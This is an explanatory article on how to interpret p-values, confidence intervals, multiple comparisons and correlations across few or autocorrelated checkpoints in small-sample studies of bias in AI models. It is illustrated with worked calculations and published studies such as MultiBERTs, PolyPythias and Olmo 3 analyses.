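# Statistical Significance and Multiple Comparisons in Small-Sample Studies of Model Bias

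## What does it mean to call a model's bias statistically significant?

Studies of bias in AI models test whether a model treats or represents demographic groups differently, for example by recommending men for a job more often than women or by making more mistakes when it transcribes some people's speech. Researchers measure the difference and very often report that it is statistically significant. This means that if no real difference existed, chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large as the one they found. By convention, "rarely" means no more than 5 percent of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers counted as an observation and how many tests they ran, and bias studies often have few observations and many tests.

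### Scores, groups and training runs

A bias score measures how differently a model treats or represents two groups. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called the Parity Gap. In one of its toy prompts, a school needs a math teacher, and the model must answer yes or no to hiring Mary. A twin prompt can ask the same about James. The Parity Gap is the model's probability of favouring one target minus its probability of favouring the other, averaged over all scenarios. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means parity. Other scores use the model's internal representations of words instead of its answers. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how closely two sets of target words lie to two sets of attribute words.

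Each score compares one pair of groups. With k groups there are k(k-1)/2 pairs, so three groups give three pairs and five groups give ten.

The model itself can also vary. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the training examples, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models so that others could study this variation. Each of five model sizes now has ten runs with different seeds, and each run has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

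### Testing one gap

In an invented audit, a researcher writes 100 hiring scenarios and puts each one to a model twice, once with Mary as the candidate and once with James. The model gives both candidates the same answer in 80 scenarios. In the other 20, it says yes only to James 15 times and only to Mary 5 times. The bias score is (15 - 5)/100 = 0.10, a gap of ten percentage points in James's favour.

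That gap is the effect size, which measures how large the difference is rather than how strong the evidence for it is. Effect sizes depend on the denominator. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. Its formula divides by only the number of prompts where the verdict changed between versions, which gives the same audit a score of (15 - 5)/20 = 0.5.

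The null hypothesis is the assumption of no difference, here that changing the name has no systematic effect on the answer. If it holds, the labels "Mary" and "James" are interchangeable within each scenario. A permutation test therefore swaps the two labels at random in some scenarios, recomputes the gap, repeats this many times, and compares the observed gap with the reshuffled ones. The 80 scenarios with matching answers add nothing to the gap. Under the null hypothesis, each of the other 20 behaves like a coin toss, and 20 fair coins split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, 4.1 percent of the time.

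The p-value is therefore 0.041. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Because 0.041 is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, the researcher may call the gap statistically significant. Marcuzzi and colleagues use a test of this kind with the same cut-off.

An audit gives a false positive if its result is significant when the name makes no difference, and a false negative if its result is non-significant when the model does favour James. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. Suppose the model truly favours James in three quarters of the cases where its answers differ. A repeat audit with 20 such cases would reach significance about 62 percent of the time and miss the bias the other 38 percent. With only ten such cases, power drops to 24 percent.

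A confidence interval is usually more informative than knowing only whether a result is significant. It gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the audit, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 19 points, so the model's lean may be trivial or serious. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95 percent is how often such intervals contain the true value over many valid uses of the method, not the probability that any single interval contains it.

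The confidence interval around a measured bias can be wide when the test set is small. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab considers a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to, and supposes that it is five points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. The test set has 500 sentences. By the post's method, which here assumes the largest possible variance, claiming bias with 95 percent confidence would take more than 11,903 sentences. With 500, the same formula gives a margin of about 25 points either side of the estimate. That bound is deliberately cautious, but a standard interval for two halves of 250 sentences, with accuracy near 50 percent, would still extend about nine points either side and include zero.

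### What a test generalises over

Suppose the model in the hiring audit always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Then its behaviour on those 100 scenarios is known with certainty, and the gap is exactly ten points. A p-value is useful only if the researcher wants to generalize to scenarios she did not write.

Every significance test generalises from the things observed to others like them. The unit of analysis is whatever the test counts as one observation, such as a word, a prompt, a checkpoint, a training run or a model. In the hiring audit the unit is the scenario, so a small p-value supports the claim that this model would show a gap on similar scenarios. It gives no information about whether the same model would show the gap if it were retrained with another seed.

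Even the narrower claim needs independent observations. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation (one response to one item) from the experimental unit, the smallest entity that researchers sample or manipulate independently. If a researcher queries a model 20 times and averages the answers, the unit of analysis is the model, and the 20 responses become one data point. Treating them as 20 independent participants is an error called pseudoreplication.

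*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example of how much the choice of unit can matter. The team trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model, with different seeds. Their bias score was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the gender lean of a system built on the model and real employment statistics. The score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a study of a single copy could have reported either a mild or a severe bias.

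Sellam and colleagues then compared two ways of using pronoun-swapped training text to reduce the bias, either training an existing model further or training one from scratch. Training from scratch appeared to work better, by 0.06 to 0.07 on the correlation. To get a p-value, they repeatedly resampled their data with replacement and measured how much the result varied. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both, all with the same models and test sentences. The 0.005 is reasonable for a claim about new seeds and these same 60 occupations, but anyone who uses it to compare the two methods in general will be far too confident.

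In a more recent study of speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times, changing only the seed, and measured its word error rate for speakers of different ethnicities. The rate for Black speakers, which was the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs, but the 95 percent interval from resampling the recordings of a single run was only 1.76 points wide. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this variation, because the six runs differed by only 0.04 points on the standard test set.

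Seeds do not always matter this much. Ginjala and colleagues found that most of the effect faded when the training speech was more varied and ran to 960 hours instead of 460. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) tracks how fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) shifts bias in a model's internal representations. Its scores barely moved across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Three runs are few, and they varied only the fine-tuning stage, but the result is a reason not to assume that every bias score depends heavily on the seed.

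Researchers also disagree about what variation between seeds means. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) interprets low consistency across seeds as a sign that the measured bias is specific to the seed more than a property of the training text or the model in general. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the large variance in their own gender-bias scores to small benchmarks and poor test items. On their interpretation, the measures are noisy and the runs may be about equally biased. A single run cannot show which interpretation is right.

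To support a claim about models in general, a test has to count each model, rather than each response, as one observation. Martorell and colleagues collected 495,936 responses, but most of their tests treat the 24 models that produced them as the sample. They chose those models to balance American and Chinese developers, so whether the results apply to models in general remains a matter of judgment. Lin advises researchers to treat results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive.

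### What the p-value is not

People misread p-values often enough that the American Statistical Association issued a formal statement, *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Two of its six principles matter most here.

A p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. The audit's p = 0.041 does not mean there is a 4.1 percent chance that the model is unbiased. The calculation assumes there is no bias, so it cannot also give the probability that there is none. Suppose an agency runs the audit on 1,000 models, of which 900 are unbiased and 100 lean towards James as strongly as in the power example, and each model gives differing answers in 20 scenarios. About 37 of the unbiased models and about 62 of the biased ones will have significant results. More than a third of the significant results are then false, although all of them have p below 0.05.

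The misreading is persistent. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings like this one in every group, including statisticians.

A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of an effect. If the hiring audit had 10,000 scenarios and 2,000 pairs of answers differed, 1,050 in James's favour and 950 in Mary's, the gap would be only one percentage point. Yet p would be about 0.03, lower than for the ten-point gap in the small audit. An apparently large difference can also fall short of significance. In PowerBench, the odds that a Chinese model refused a power-shifting request were 2.32 times those for an American one, but with 12 models on each side p was 0.067. This result is not evidence that the two sets of models behave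 alike.

The statement also cautions against conclusions that rest only on which side of a threshold a p-value falls. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), for example, classes any bias score between -0.088 and 0.088 as neutral, a cut-off derived from a t-test (a standard comparison of two averages) with 1,000 values per group. Scores of 0.087 and 0.089 are therefore classed differently, even though the evidence for bias is practically identical.

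Statisticians still disagree about how far to take this. A 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, reprinted in Amstat News, replied that p-values are important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. It asked authors to describe which sources of variation their uncertainty figures cover and, where possible, which they leave out. For a bias study, that means stating whether the p-value covers variation from new prompts, seeds or models.

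### An example study

The 2016 statement also says that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, because a p-value picked from a large set means little by itself. The set grows quickly even in a small study. In an invented example, a team trains one language model with one seed for five epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. It compares five demographic groups, which gives ten pairs, on two bias measures, say WEAT and a prompt-based score. The team could analyse the results in two ways.

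| Question | Observations in each test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bias score for this pair rise or fall over training? | 5 checkpoints | 10 pairs × 2 measures = 20 |
| Does this pair show a gap at this epoch? | the words or prompts of the measure | 10 pairs × 2 measures × 5 epochs = 100 |

The 20 trend tests use the checkpoint as their unit of analysis. Each has only five observations, which are not independent because each checkpoint is trained from the one before. The 100 single-epoch tests use words or prompts as their unit and apply to the model at that epoch. The study used only one seed, so neither analysis can show whether a bias that grew over these five epochs would grow again in another run.

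In a larger study of the same general kind, Van der Wal and colleagues followed three gender-bias measures through training, with ten seeds at each model size, and plotted the median and spread across seeds at each checkpoint. One measure shifted suddenly towards male words somewhere between training steps 100 and 1,000, around when the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement.

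## What can a correlation across a handful of checkpoints show?

In the example study, each of the 20 trend tests correlates five bias scores with the epoch number. Published studies compare similarly few checkpoints. Several recent ones use Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a copy after each main stage of training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) and *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) each compare four of these stages, and *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares eight checkpoints from the later part of training.

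Checkpoints from one run are not independent, but even if they were, correlations across so few of them would be hard to interpret.

### Thresholds and intervals for Pearson's r

Pearson's r measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x - mean of x)(y - mean of y) / sqrt(Σ(x - mean of x)² · Σ(y - mean of y)²)

Here x is the epoch number and y is the bias score. A correlation of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line, -1 means that they lie on a falling line, and 0 means that they have no linear trend. Spearman's rho applies the same formula to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the score rises from each checkpoint to the next, even if the increases are uneven.

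To test r, a researcher computes

t = r·sqrt((n-2)/(1-r²))

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n-2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of observations. If the observations are independent and the bias scores vary normally around a constant average, this p-value is exact even for tiny samples. The catch is how large r must be.

| Observations | Smallest r, in either direction, with p below 0.05 | Approximate 95% interval around an observed r of 0.9 |
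|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.950 | -0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.444 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The thresholds are high because chance easily produces large correlations when n is small. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives the distribution of r for unrelated, normally distributed data as proportional to (1-r²) raised to the power n/2-2. With four observations the exponent is zero, so every correlation between -1 and 1 is equally likely, and r will be above 0.8 or below -0.8 one time in five. With five observations this happens about one time in ten, and with ten observations less than one time in a hundred.

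The intervals in the table come from the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale of r so that its sampling error is roughly normal. SciPy uses it by default. For r = 0.9 at n = 5:

1. The transformed value is arctanh(0.9) = 1.472.
2. Its standard error is 1/sqrt(n-3) = 1/sqrt(2) = 0.707.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.086 to 2.858.
4. Transforming back with tanh gives 0.09 to 0.99.

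A correlation of 0.9 over five epochs is statistically significant, but the true correlation could be almost anything above zero. This range comes from the Fisher interval, which is rough for so small a sample and assumes that both variables are normal, which epoch numbers are not. For example, with four observations, an r of 0.96 has a p-value of 0.04, yet its Fisher interval just includes zero. A better method would still give a wide interval with only five points.

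### Spearman's rho and the number of possible orderings

Spearman's test does not require normally distributed data. If bias has no association with training time and the observations are independent, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. A researcher can list all the orderings and count how many give a rho at least as extreme as the observed one.

Four scores have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. Only one rises at every step and only one falls at every step, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. Four checkpoints therefore can't produce a significant result at the 5 percent level in this test. The minimum is 2/120, or 0.017, with five scores and 2/720, or 0.003, with six.

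*Deep and shallow biases in language models* reports that Olmo 3's total bias proportion was 17.8 percent in the pretrained model, then 35.8, 46.2 and 51.5 percent after three further stages of training. The proportion rises at every stage, but the exact Spearman p-value is 0.083. Numbering the stages 1 to 4 and computing Pearson's r gives 0.969, with p = 0.031. Pearson's p-value is smaller because the test assumes normal errors, which nobody can check with four points, and treats the stages as equally spaced, which has no particular justification. Neither p-value deserves much weight. A test with prompts as its unit could still give good evidence that two particular stages of this model differ.

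Many researchers never see the exact Spearman p-value, because software often puts rho into the t formula above. That works well in large samples. In small ones it can be badly off, as the full set of strong positive results at n = 5 shows:

| Spearman's rho | Exact two-sided p | p from the t formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2/120 = 0.017 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10/120 = 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 16/120 = 0.133 | 0.104 |
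| 0.7 | 28/120 = 0.233 | 0.188 |

The 10 in the second row can be checked by hand. Without ties, rho = 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n²-1)), where d is the difference between an observation's two ranks. Swapping two neighbouring scores in a perfectly rising sequence of five makes Σd² equal to 2, which gives a rho of 0.9. Five scores have four neighbouring pairs, so four orderings have a rho of 0.9 and one has a rho of 1. Another five are equally extreme in the falling direction, which brings the total to 10.

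A bias score that rises over five epochs with one small dip is therefore significant by the t formula but not by the exact count. If the sequence is perfectly ordered, the formula divides by zero, so t becomes infinite and p comes out as 0. This happens even with four checkpoints, where the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.083.

SciPy's documentation describes the p-value from its standard Spearman function as accurate only for very large samples, of more than 500 observations, and suggests a permutation test for smaller ones. In its example with six observations, the approximate p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. Version 1.17.0 of SciPy added a function, spearmanrho, that can compute exact p-values even when some scores tie, but its default is still the approximation. In one five-point example with a tie, the default gives 0.089 and the exact method gives 0.133. For R users,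 the CRAN package *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test* includes the precomputed exact distribution for up to 22 observations.

There is no good reason to use the approximation for five checkpoints, since a computer can go through all 120 orderings almost instantly. But the exact test allows very few p-values, which is a serious constraint when correcting for many tests.

Other exact tests also have a minimum p-value. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of models for job recommendation, uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare bias scores for 28 professions between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. The test's smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2^n for n pairs, or about 0.000000007 for 28 professions. Two of the fine-tuned models reached this minimum because the scores for all 28 professions moved in the same direction. With five pairs the minimum would be 2/32, or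 0.0625, so a comparison of two methods over five professions could never be significant at the 5 percent level.

### How much one score can matter

When n is 5, a single score can decide the result. An example in the SciPy documentation has x values of 1 to 5 and y values of 10, 9, 2.5, 6 and 4. The y values could be a model's bias scores, in percentage points, after each of five epochs. The correlation is -0.743 with p = 0.151, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from -0.98 to 0.41. A researcher would report no significant trend.

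If the third score were 7 instead of 2.5, perhaps because a different set of prompts happened to give a higher reading at that epoch, the correlation would be -0.993 and p would fall to about 0.0006. The best-fitting line would still fall by 1.5 points per epoch, because the third epoch is exactly in the middle and its score doesn't affect the slope. The correlation would be stronger only because the scores would lie closer to the line.

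Switching to ranks does not help much here, because Spearman's rho goes from -0.7 to -1 and its exact p-value from 0.233 to 0.017. A study this small should print or plot all five scores so that readers can see whether the result depends on one of them. Recomputing the correlation with each checkpoint left out in turn is also useful, although it leaves only four points.

### Missed trends and exaggerated ones

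High thresholds also mean low power. If epoch and bias are both normally distributed and their true correlation is 0.5, a Pearson test on five observations would detect it about 13 percent of the time. Even if the true correlation were 0.8, the test would detect it only about 40 percent of the time.

The results that do reach significance are also misleading. At n = 5, r must be at least 0.878 in size to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least three quarters. If all 20 trends in the example study had a true correlation of 0.5, two or three would be significant on average. The paper would then report almost perfect trends for those group pairs and no trend for the other 17 or 18, although the underlying trend was equally strong in all of them.

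*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two quantities for this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. For unbiased, normally distributed estimates, a study with 80 percent power has an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 and almost no risk of a wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent. Correlations near 1 are not normally distributed, so these figures do not carry over exactly to trend tests, but the pattern is the same.

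Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people which appeared to find that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a p-value of 0.015. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of more than about 6.5 points could have been significant. Earlier research on births suggests that any real difference would be well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. A sample of thousands was too small for an effect of that size, so whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect and the amount of noise.

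The calculation needs a guess at the true effect, and the study's own estimate is the wrong one to use because it may already be inflated. Gelman and Carlin take theirs from outside evidence. Bertoldo, Zandonella and Altoè (2022) likewise advise against relying on a noisy pilot study, and add that published estimates may also be inflated because significant results are more likely to be published. There may be little outside evidence on bias trends, but studies with many seeds, such as PolyPythias, are probably the best place to look.

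Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these quantities help neither with designing a study nor with interpreting its results (Type M, for magnitude, is the exaggeration error). They prefer the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could be significant, or an estimate adjusted for selection. In an earlier blog post, *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) wrote that researchers can understand low power and selection without them. For correlations across checkpoints, the critical effect size is simpler to use, because the thresholds in the table above are critical effect sizes and looking one up requires no guess about the true correlation.

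Both sides agree that the inflation comes from selecting significant results. A study that reports all 20 correlations, with intervals, avoids most of it because readers see every estimate, not only the largest ones. Each estimate will still be very imprecise.

Low power also limits what a null result can show, even in studies with more than a handful of observations. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 24 reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It describes their performance on a standard benchmark as uncorrelated with gender bias (rho = -0.09, p = 0.69). An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from -0.48 to 0.33. With 24 models, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 30 percent of the time. The result rules out a strong relationship, but a moderate one in either direction remains possible.

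### How many observations a stable correlation needs

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated populations of a million cases with a known correlation, drew 100,000 samples from each, and recalculated the correlation as each sample grew from 20 cases to 1,000. They recorded the point after which the estimate stayed within about 0.1 of the true value. For a true correlation of 0.2, which is typical in personality research, 80 percent of the samples had reached that point by 238 cases. Their rule of thumb is that a sample should approach 250 cases.

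Their real data show how far an early estimate can drift. In an online questionnaire, the correlation between two personality scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. Both values were highly significant, but the first was far too high.

A misplaced parenthesis in the original code made the program measure the tolerated error in units of r, without the Fisher transformation that the paper described. The corrected code, *corEvol* on Schönbrodt's GitHub account (nicebread), gives results for both versions. For weak correlations the difference is small. For a true correlation of 0.7, the required sample is 66 in units of r and 261 on the transformed scale, because an error of 0.1 on that scale allows a smaller error in r when r is high. The authors now argue that units of r are the better choice, and in those units strong correlations stabilise sooner than weak ones.

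The figure of 250 is a standard for precision, and fewer observations can be enough for a study that is only meant to show whether bias rises or falls. Still, the smallest sample in the simulation was 20 cases, four times the number of epochs in the example study. Even PolyPythias, which has an unusually complete record, has only 154 checkpoints per run, too few to meet the standard even if they were independent.

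### A study with ten checkpoints

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) studies training stability, not demographic bias, but it faces the same statistical problem and handles it carefully. The team took ten checkpoints from one training run of a small language model and gave each a sensitivity score. They then made a tiny change to a copy of each checkpoint, trained the original and the copy on the same data, and measured how quickly the two drifted apart.

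The sensitivity score had a correlation of 0.731 with the growth of the gap, above the significance threshold of 0.632 for ten observations. But two much simpler measures had higher correlations. The correlation was 0.872 for the learning rate, which controls how large each training step is, and 0.892 for the size of the model's updates. The sensitivity score may only have reflected that bigger steps push models apart faster.

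To check, Liu and colleagues computed a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing what the two simpler measures explain. It was 0.692 (p = 0.057), barely lower than before. But each control variable removes a degree of freedom, leaving six instead of eight and raising the significance threshold from 0.632 to 0.707. With eight degrees of freedom, the same correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.027.

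With ten checkpoints, the Fisher interval for the correlation, adjusted for the two controls, runs from about -0.02 to 0.94. That range includes both a useless score and an excellent one, so the p-value of 0.057 should not be read as showing that the score adds nothing, or as a near-success.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the growth at each checkpoint from the other nine. Adding the sensitivity score reduced the average error by 14.5 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 3.3 percent increase to a 30.7 percent reduction (p = 0.143). They acknowledge that the result does not establish a reliable advantage.

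They then predicted each of three training runs, which had different seeds, from the other two. Adding the score reduced the error for two of the four outcomes and increased it for the other two, so they concluded that the score had no consistent advantage over the simpler measures. Their significance test flips the sign of each run's result, and three runs allow only eight combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/8, or 0.25. One of the four outcomes reached that minimum, and it was one for which the score had increased the error.

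## Can checkpoints from one training run count as separate observations?

Pearson's and Spearman's tests both assume that checkpoints are independent observations, which is usually false within a single training run. Epoch 3 starts from the weights produced by epoch 2, so if the batches in epoch 2 happened to push a model towards male pronouns, the checkpoint after epoch 3 will probably still show some of that push. Statisticians call this dependence between successive values autocorrelation.

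Autocorrelation can make random variation look like a trend. Five unrelated scores tend to jump up and down, so a steady rise among them is surprising. If each score is the previous one plus a small random change, steady rises and falls are much more common.

### Nonsense correlations

The British statistician Udny Yule described the problem in 1926, in a paper on what he called "nonsense-correlations" between time series. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages in England and Wales and the death rate both fell. The correlation between the yearly figures was 0.95, although nobody believed that church weddings caused deaths. Yule also experimented with random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Independent random walks produced far larger correlations than independent observations would.

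In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 values each and used one walk in each pair to predict the other. The usual t-test found a significant relationship at the 5 percent level in about three quarters of the pairs. Peter Phillips showed in 1986 that longer series do not solve the problem.

Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that using ranks is no safer, even though ranks keep only the order of a series' values, not how far it has wandered. In their simulations of independent walks with 2,000 steps, the standard tests for Spearman's rho and for Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, gave false positives about 94 percent of the time.

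With 2,000 independent observations, a rho of 0.044 is significant at the 5 percent level. But between random walks, rho has a standard deviation of about 0.47, and more than a third of the simulated pairs had a rho above 0.5 or below -0.5. Xie and Zhu had to raise the threshold to about 0.81 to bring the false positive rate down to 5 percent.

Collecting more values makes the standard test's false positive rate worse. After rescaling, a long random walk looks just like a short one, so the correlations stay as spread out as before. But the test's significance threshold shrinks towards zero, so the false positive rate approaches 100 percent.

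An ordinary permutation test also fails. It needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it does assume that the values are interchangeable, and successive values of a random walk are not. Shuffling turns a smooth, wandering line into a jagged one, which rarely correlates strongly with another line. The observed correlation is between two smooth lines, so it nearly always looks extreme compared with the correlations from shuffled data. The exact Spearman test is a permutation test and has the same flaw.

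Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, measured how often a permutation test wrongly rejects independence when it uses distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships. The test rejected independence for 282 of 300 unrelated pairs at 100 steps, and for all 300 at both 500 and 2,000 steps. When they applied it to the individual random steps instead of the running totals, it rejected about 5 percent of the time, as expected.

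### Five checkpoints instead of two thousand

The 94 percent rate applies to two long random walks. The trend tests in the example study use only five checkpoints and correlate the bias score with the epoch number, which rises in a straight line, so finding their false positive rate requires a separate calculation.

Suppose a bias score follows a random walk, with independent steps that are equally likely to go up or down. Five checkpoints have four steps between them, and the scores are perfectly ordered only if all four steps go the same way, which has probability 2/16, or 12.5 percent. With five scores, the exact Spearman test is significant at the 5 percent level only for a perfect ordering, so its false positive rate is 12.5 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for independent scores.

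A rho of 0.9 is also significant under the t formula. If the steps all come from the same symmetric distribution, this rule has a false positive rate of exactly one in three, compared with 8.3 percent for independent scores.

Real bias scores probably do not follow a pure random walk. Some of the variation is measurement noise from using a limited set of prompts. This noise does not carry over to the next checkpoint, so it lowers the false positive rate. Chance movements would raise the rate if they tended to continue in the same direction for several epochs. Five scores are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

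A study that correlates two bias measures over many checkpoints is closer to Xie and Zhu's setting. Suppose WEAT is correlated with a prompt-based score across the 154 checkpoints of one PolyPythias run. A correlation of 0.16 would pass the standard significance test. But if both scores drift like random walks, even 0.6 would not be unusual, because the spread of correlations is about as wide at 100 steps as at 2,000.

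### How much scores vary between epochs and between seeds

How long a random fluctuation lasts depends on the model and the measure. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which it fades within about an epoch. They trained a small neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. Their fairness score is the average of the gaps between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate.

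The team tested which random choices matter most. In 50 runs they kept the order of the training examples fixed and changed the starting weights. The runs' fairness scores rose and fell together over the epochs, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. In another 50 runs they kept the starting weights fixed and changed the order, and the average correlation was 0.04. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the order of the data.

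Ganesh and colleagues then continued training 1,000 checkpoints from 50 runs, using the same sequence of batches for all of them. The fairness scores converged on similar values regardless of the earlier training. In this network, each late checkpoint mostly reflects the data order of its own epoch, so successive scores may be close to independent.

The team concluded that a single run can replace many for estimating how much fairness varies. They compared scores from 200 runs with scores from epochs 100 to 300 of one run, and the two cumulative distributions never differed by more than 0.07. They also reported a p-value of 0.712 and described it as the probability that both sets of scores come from the same distribution. The American Statistical Association has warned against this misreading of p-values, and the small difference between the distributions is better evidence for the team's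 conclusion.

This shortcut could save a lot of computing, but it applies in few settings. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and its accuracy had levelled off before epoch 100, but a trend test usually covers the period when a model is still changing. Large language models are also trained on most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, so they may never reach a comparable plateau.

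Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, found lasting differences between runs. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two similar models that predict missing words. Each test sentence had a blank followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse". For each of 923 professions, they computed a bias score by dividing the probability of "he" in the blank by the probability of "she".

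Scores kept changing after the training loss had levelled off. Across the late checkpoints of the one RoBERTa run, the standard deviation of a profession's score ranged from 21 to 95 percent of its mean. For BERT, Tang and Jiang had five runs with different seeds. They averaged each profession's score over the late checkpoints of each run, and these averages correlated at only about 0.60 between runs.

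Averaging removes much of the fluctuation between checkpoints, so the remaining disagreement suggests that the runs ended up with different biases. If so, taking more checkpoints from one BERT run would not have shown the bias of another run. A researcher needs to check the shortcut of Ganesh and colleagues against at least a few other runs before relying on it for a new model.

The MultiBERTs, whose bias scores varied widely between seeds, belong to the same early work on BERT. In 2025, PolyPythias extended the evidence to models that generate text, although its largest model has only 410 million parameters. Its fifty runs include ten at each model size. The checkpoints from those ten runs provide 1,540 values of any bias score, but only ten independent observations for a claim about what happens when someone trains such a model again.

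### What comparisons of Olmo 3's training stages can support

Recent studies of Olmo 3 compare one checkpoint from the end of each training stage. Their data can show that two checkpoints score differently, and prompts are a suitable unit of analysis for that claim. For the broader claim that a training stage generally raises bias, each run of that stage is one observation, so a single model provides only one.

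*Deep and shallow biases in language models* provides very good evidence that two checkpoints differ. The study measures repetition, not demographic bias. It gives a model each prompt 30 times, such as a request to choose a random popular butterfly, and counts the prompt as biased if one answer makes up more than 65 percent of the replies. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, raised the share of biased prompts by 18 percentage points. With 4,442 prompts, the 95 percent interval extends only about two points either side of this difference, even if the calculation ignores that both models answered the same prompts. The interval covers variation between prompts but not between repeated fine-tuning runs.

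An appendix to the same study shows that a training stage can be repeated. The main text describes all four checkpoints as public releases, but according to the appendix, the team reran the fine-tuning because the version it needed was not public. The rerun scored close to the official model on three ability benchmarks, for example 30.4 against 29.7 on a set of hard science questions. The paper gives no such comparison for bias, and similar ability scores are only weak evidence of similar bias, as the speech recognition runs of Ginjala and colleagues showed.

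*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* asked each checkpoint to write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. It reports the odds that the worker was a woman, relative to the base model:

| Checkpoint | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
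| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The team generated 9,600 stories from only 30 profiles: 15 occupations, each with and without a university degree. The analysis sensibly groups stories from the same profile when it calculates standard errors. All three intervals exclude 1, so the later checkpoints differ from the base model. The apparent climb from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain because the intervals overlap heavily and the paper does not report a direct test between the later checkpoints.

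Part of the difference from the base model may also come from the prompts. A base model continues text and is not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to complete, but asked the later checkpoints to write a story. Repeated runs would not remove this problem, because every run would have the same difference in prompt format.

To test the broader claim, a study needs many separately trained models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers. Each model chose between two job applicants, one of whom had a name and graduation year that were varied to signal race, gender and age. Post-training lowered the chance that a model would pick an older applicant by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the chance fell in eight of the ten models.

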